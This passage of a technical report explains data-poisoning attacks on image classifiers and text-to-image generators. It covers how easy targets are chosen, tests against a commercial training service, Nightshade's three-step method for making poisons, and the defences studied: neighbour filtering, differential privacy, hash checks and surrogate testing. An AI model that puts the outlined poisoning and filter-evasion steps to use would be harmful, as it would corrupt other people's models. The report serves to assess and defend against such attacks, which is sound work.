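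Some of the successes on low-EPA images may not be due to poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and attack class, a clean model already predicted the attack class. The paper removes these combinations when it compares attack classes, but doesn't mention removing them from the comparison by EPA.

EPA made more difference when the attacker had fewer poisons. The table gives the success rates of gradient matching on images of dogs.

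| Share of training images poisoned | High-EPA targets | Low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

The score is much less informative about ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, compared with −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, gradient matching worked more often on the high-EPA images than on the low-EPA ones. The paper attributes this to underfitting caused by having only 500 training images per class.

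EPA gives one score per image, whatever the attack class. For a specific class such as Peter, the paper measures how large a single gradient step would have to be to change a clean network's answer:

$$d(x_t,y_a)=\min\{\eta>0:\ f\big(x_t;\,\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\ell(x_t,y_a;\theta)\big)=y_a\}$$

A smaller distance d should mean an easier attack. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack class with the highest success rate had a smaller average distance than the one with the lowest.

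The study assumed an attacker who knew the victim's training data and architecture. An attacker without that knowledge could compute both scores on surrogate models, but the study doesn't show whether surrogates trained on other photographs would identify the same easy targets.

### Tests on a commercial service

Two teams tested their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on whatever data the customer uploads. It hides the architecture and training settings.

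Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images that MetaPoison had altered using ResNet20 surrogates. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the models classified the target bird as a dog a little over 15% of the time. With so few models, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a copy of ImageNet in which they had poisoned 0.1% of the images by gradient matching on a ResNet-18. They used one target image and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32, four times the limit in their strictest ImageNet tests. The attacker's chosen class was among the model's top five choices for the target image in all five runs, and was its first choice in one. The poisons clearly affected the models, but a system that uses only the first choice would have given the attacker's class in only that one run.

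In both tests, the surrogates had learned from the same public data set that the team uploaded, so the attacker knew the data but not the service's architecture or settings. The teams also supplied the whole training set with its labels, which meant the poisons didn't have to survive collection, an outside filter or another person's labelling. Even with these advantages, the attacks achieved only modest success rates.

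### Poisoning image generators

Nightshade attacks models that generate pictures from text. Artists could use it to discourage companies from scraping their work. A successful attack might make a model draw a cat whenever someone asks for a dog. The attacker makes the poisons in three steps:

1. Collect genuine pictures of dogs whose captions clearly refer to dogs.
2. Use an openly available image generator to produce typical pictures of cats.
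3. Alter each dog picture so that its features in that generator match those of one of the cats, while a penalty limits the visible change.

The third step is a form of feature collision. Shan and colleagues also make the poisons consistent with one another so that their effects on training add up. Genuine pictures of dogs vary more, so their effects partly cancel.

The team trained one model from scratch and updated three pretrained ones. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned samples, and more than 84% of the time with 200. So few poisoned samples can work partly because only a small share of training images show any one subject. In a collection of 600 million images, only about 0.1% had captions that mentioned dogs.

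A small update is much easier to poison than a full training run. The team updated each pretrained model on 100,000 clean images, which at that rate would include only about 100 dogs, so 100 poisons would match the number of real dog pictures. For the model trained from scratch, the attack needed poisons equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the subject. If that proportion held for all 600 million images, an attack on "dog" would need at least 12,000 poisons.

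In the main tests, the attacker had the victim's feature extractor from before the update, but the images the attacker altered did not overlap with the victim's new training images. Knowing the extractor was enough for the attack to work, as it was in early feature-collision experiments on classifiers. Shan and colleagues also report strong transfer when the attacker uses a different generator from the victim's. The generators differed in both architecture and, in part, pretraining data, so the results don't show how much either difference matters alone.

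Later research made Nightshade much easier to counter. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the publicly available protection tools to make poisoned examples and trained a detector on them. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed also learns what the perturbations look like and removes them, which restores the picture.

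A company may not need a specialised tool to remove perturbations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) removed them by giving ordinary image-editing models a short text instruction. This worked against six protection schemes and did better than existing specialised attacks on them. But running such a model on the data before training adds to the cost of processing a large collection.

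### How much does secrecy help?

White-box tests overstate the typical risk from an outsider. Gradient matching succeeded 79% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's architecture and clean data, far more often than the attacks on the commercial service did. The polytope attacks were also less effective when the attacker lacked the extractor's training images.

Keeping the training data secret is still weak protection. The malware attack kept most of its effectiveness without any of the victim's apps, and Nightshade and the attack on radio receivers worked without the victim's new training data. A company also can't keep its data secret if it trains on content from a public list of web addresses or starts from a downloaded feature extractor.

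The low average success rate mainly protects against an attacker who has one fixed target and one attempt. An attacker who can pick the easiest targets among thousands of customers and try again after every update may do much better. A company can use a white-box test as a cautious estimate of what such an attacker could achieve, and shouldn't count on secrecy to keep the risk below that estimate.

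### Filtering by neighbours

One common defence, Deep k-NN, computes the features of every training image and finds the k nearest neighbours of each. It removes any image whose label isn't the most common one among its neighbours. For example, it would remove a poison labelled as Peter if most of its neighbours were photographs labelled as Maria.

The table shows how the filter performed against Bullseye Polytope in the standard frog test, where the victim fine-tuned on 500 images. The numbers of removed images are averages.

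| Poisons | Neighbours checked (k) | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No filter | – | – | 42.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 10 | No filter | – | – | 57.75% |
| 10 | 10 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 10 | 22 | 31.2 | 9.9 | 0.25% |

With five poisons and k = 10, the filter stopped the attack but also removed about 21 clean images, or 4% of the data. With ten poisons and the same k, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time, because the poisons began to count as one another's neighbours. The defender has to choose k without knowing how many poisons there are.

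The filter also relies on the target's own class being in the training data. When the target was a flower, which belonged to none of the victim's classes, an attack with 25 poisons still succeeded 66% of the time with k = 50. For the face-recognition company, this would be like an attack using a photograph of someone who isn't a customer. The training data would contain no genuine photographs of that person to help the filter detect the poisons.

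Other attacks evade the filter. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of gradient-matching poisons were distributed like those of clean images, so filters did little better than random guessing. Poisons made with MetaPoison also didn't cluster around the target.

### Limiting each example's influence

Differential privacy is a property of training methods that limit how much any one example can affect the result. The simplest form requires that changing one training example multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^κ, where a smaller κ means stronger protection. Changing n examples can then multiply it by at most e^{nκ}.

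For instance, suppose a clean model would identify Maria as Peter with probability 0.1%, and κ is 0.5. Five poisons can raise this probability by a factor of at most e^{2.5}, or about 12, to 1.2%. This limit holds whatever surrogate the attacker used. With 500 poisons, the limit is far above 100%, so it does not constrain the probability.

Training methods usually do this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise, which also makes it harder for the model to learn from clean images. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues could reduce gradient matching's success rate below 15% only by losing more than 20% in accuracy on clean images. Few companies would accept that loss in a face-recognition system.

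### Checking where data came from

To prevent split-view poisoning, the maker of a data set can publish a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so the user's software can reject any file whose hash doesn't match the published one. Carlini and colleagues recommended a way of doing this, which six of the data sets they studied now follow.

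Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as pictures that a website has resized. When the team downloaded LAION-400M again within a year of its release, about 180 million images, well over a third of the collection, no longer closely matched the originals. Rejecting every changed file would therefore discard a lot of usable data. Hashes also help only if the download software checks them. Two of the older face collections published hashes, but nearly all the download tools did not check them.

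For snapshots, the team suggests copying pages in random order, or delaying new edits long enough for trusted moderators to reverse bad ones. Neither these measures nor hashes help if the data was already poisoned when the maker first collected it. A company can limit that risk by capping how many images it accepts from any one source. Huang and colleagues advise applying the cap to each class as well as to the whole data set, because an attacker who controls only a small share of the data set can still succeed if that share makes up much of one class.

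### Testing with several surrogates

A company can also estimate its risk by attacking its own model before release. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose testing a deliberately varied selection. They compare networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar.

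Their procedure uses at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should be similar to the company's model, with a CKA of about 0.55 or higher, and at least one should be dissimilar, at about 0.35 or lower. The dissimilar surrogates are meant to reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss. The company measures how well attacks made on each surrogate transfer, then uses regression to estimate the overall risk.

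Cox and Bunzel designed this for evasion and report no experiments with it. Applying it to poisoning would take much more computation because the company would have to retrain its model for every set of poisons it tests. CKA may also be a less useful guide, since networks can respond similarly to small pixel changes even when their internal features differ.

The procedure doesn't specify what data to train the surrogates on, which matters when the attacker lacks the company's training data. To imitate that attacker, the company could train some surrogates on photographs it has kept out of the model's training data and others on public photographs of strangers. It would then make poisons with each group of surrogates, add them to the real training data and retrain the model. Including customers whose photographs have low EPA scores in the test would show how well the system resists an attacker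 who can choose the target.
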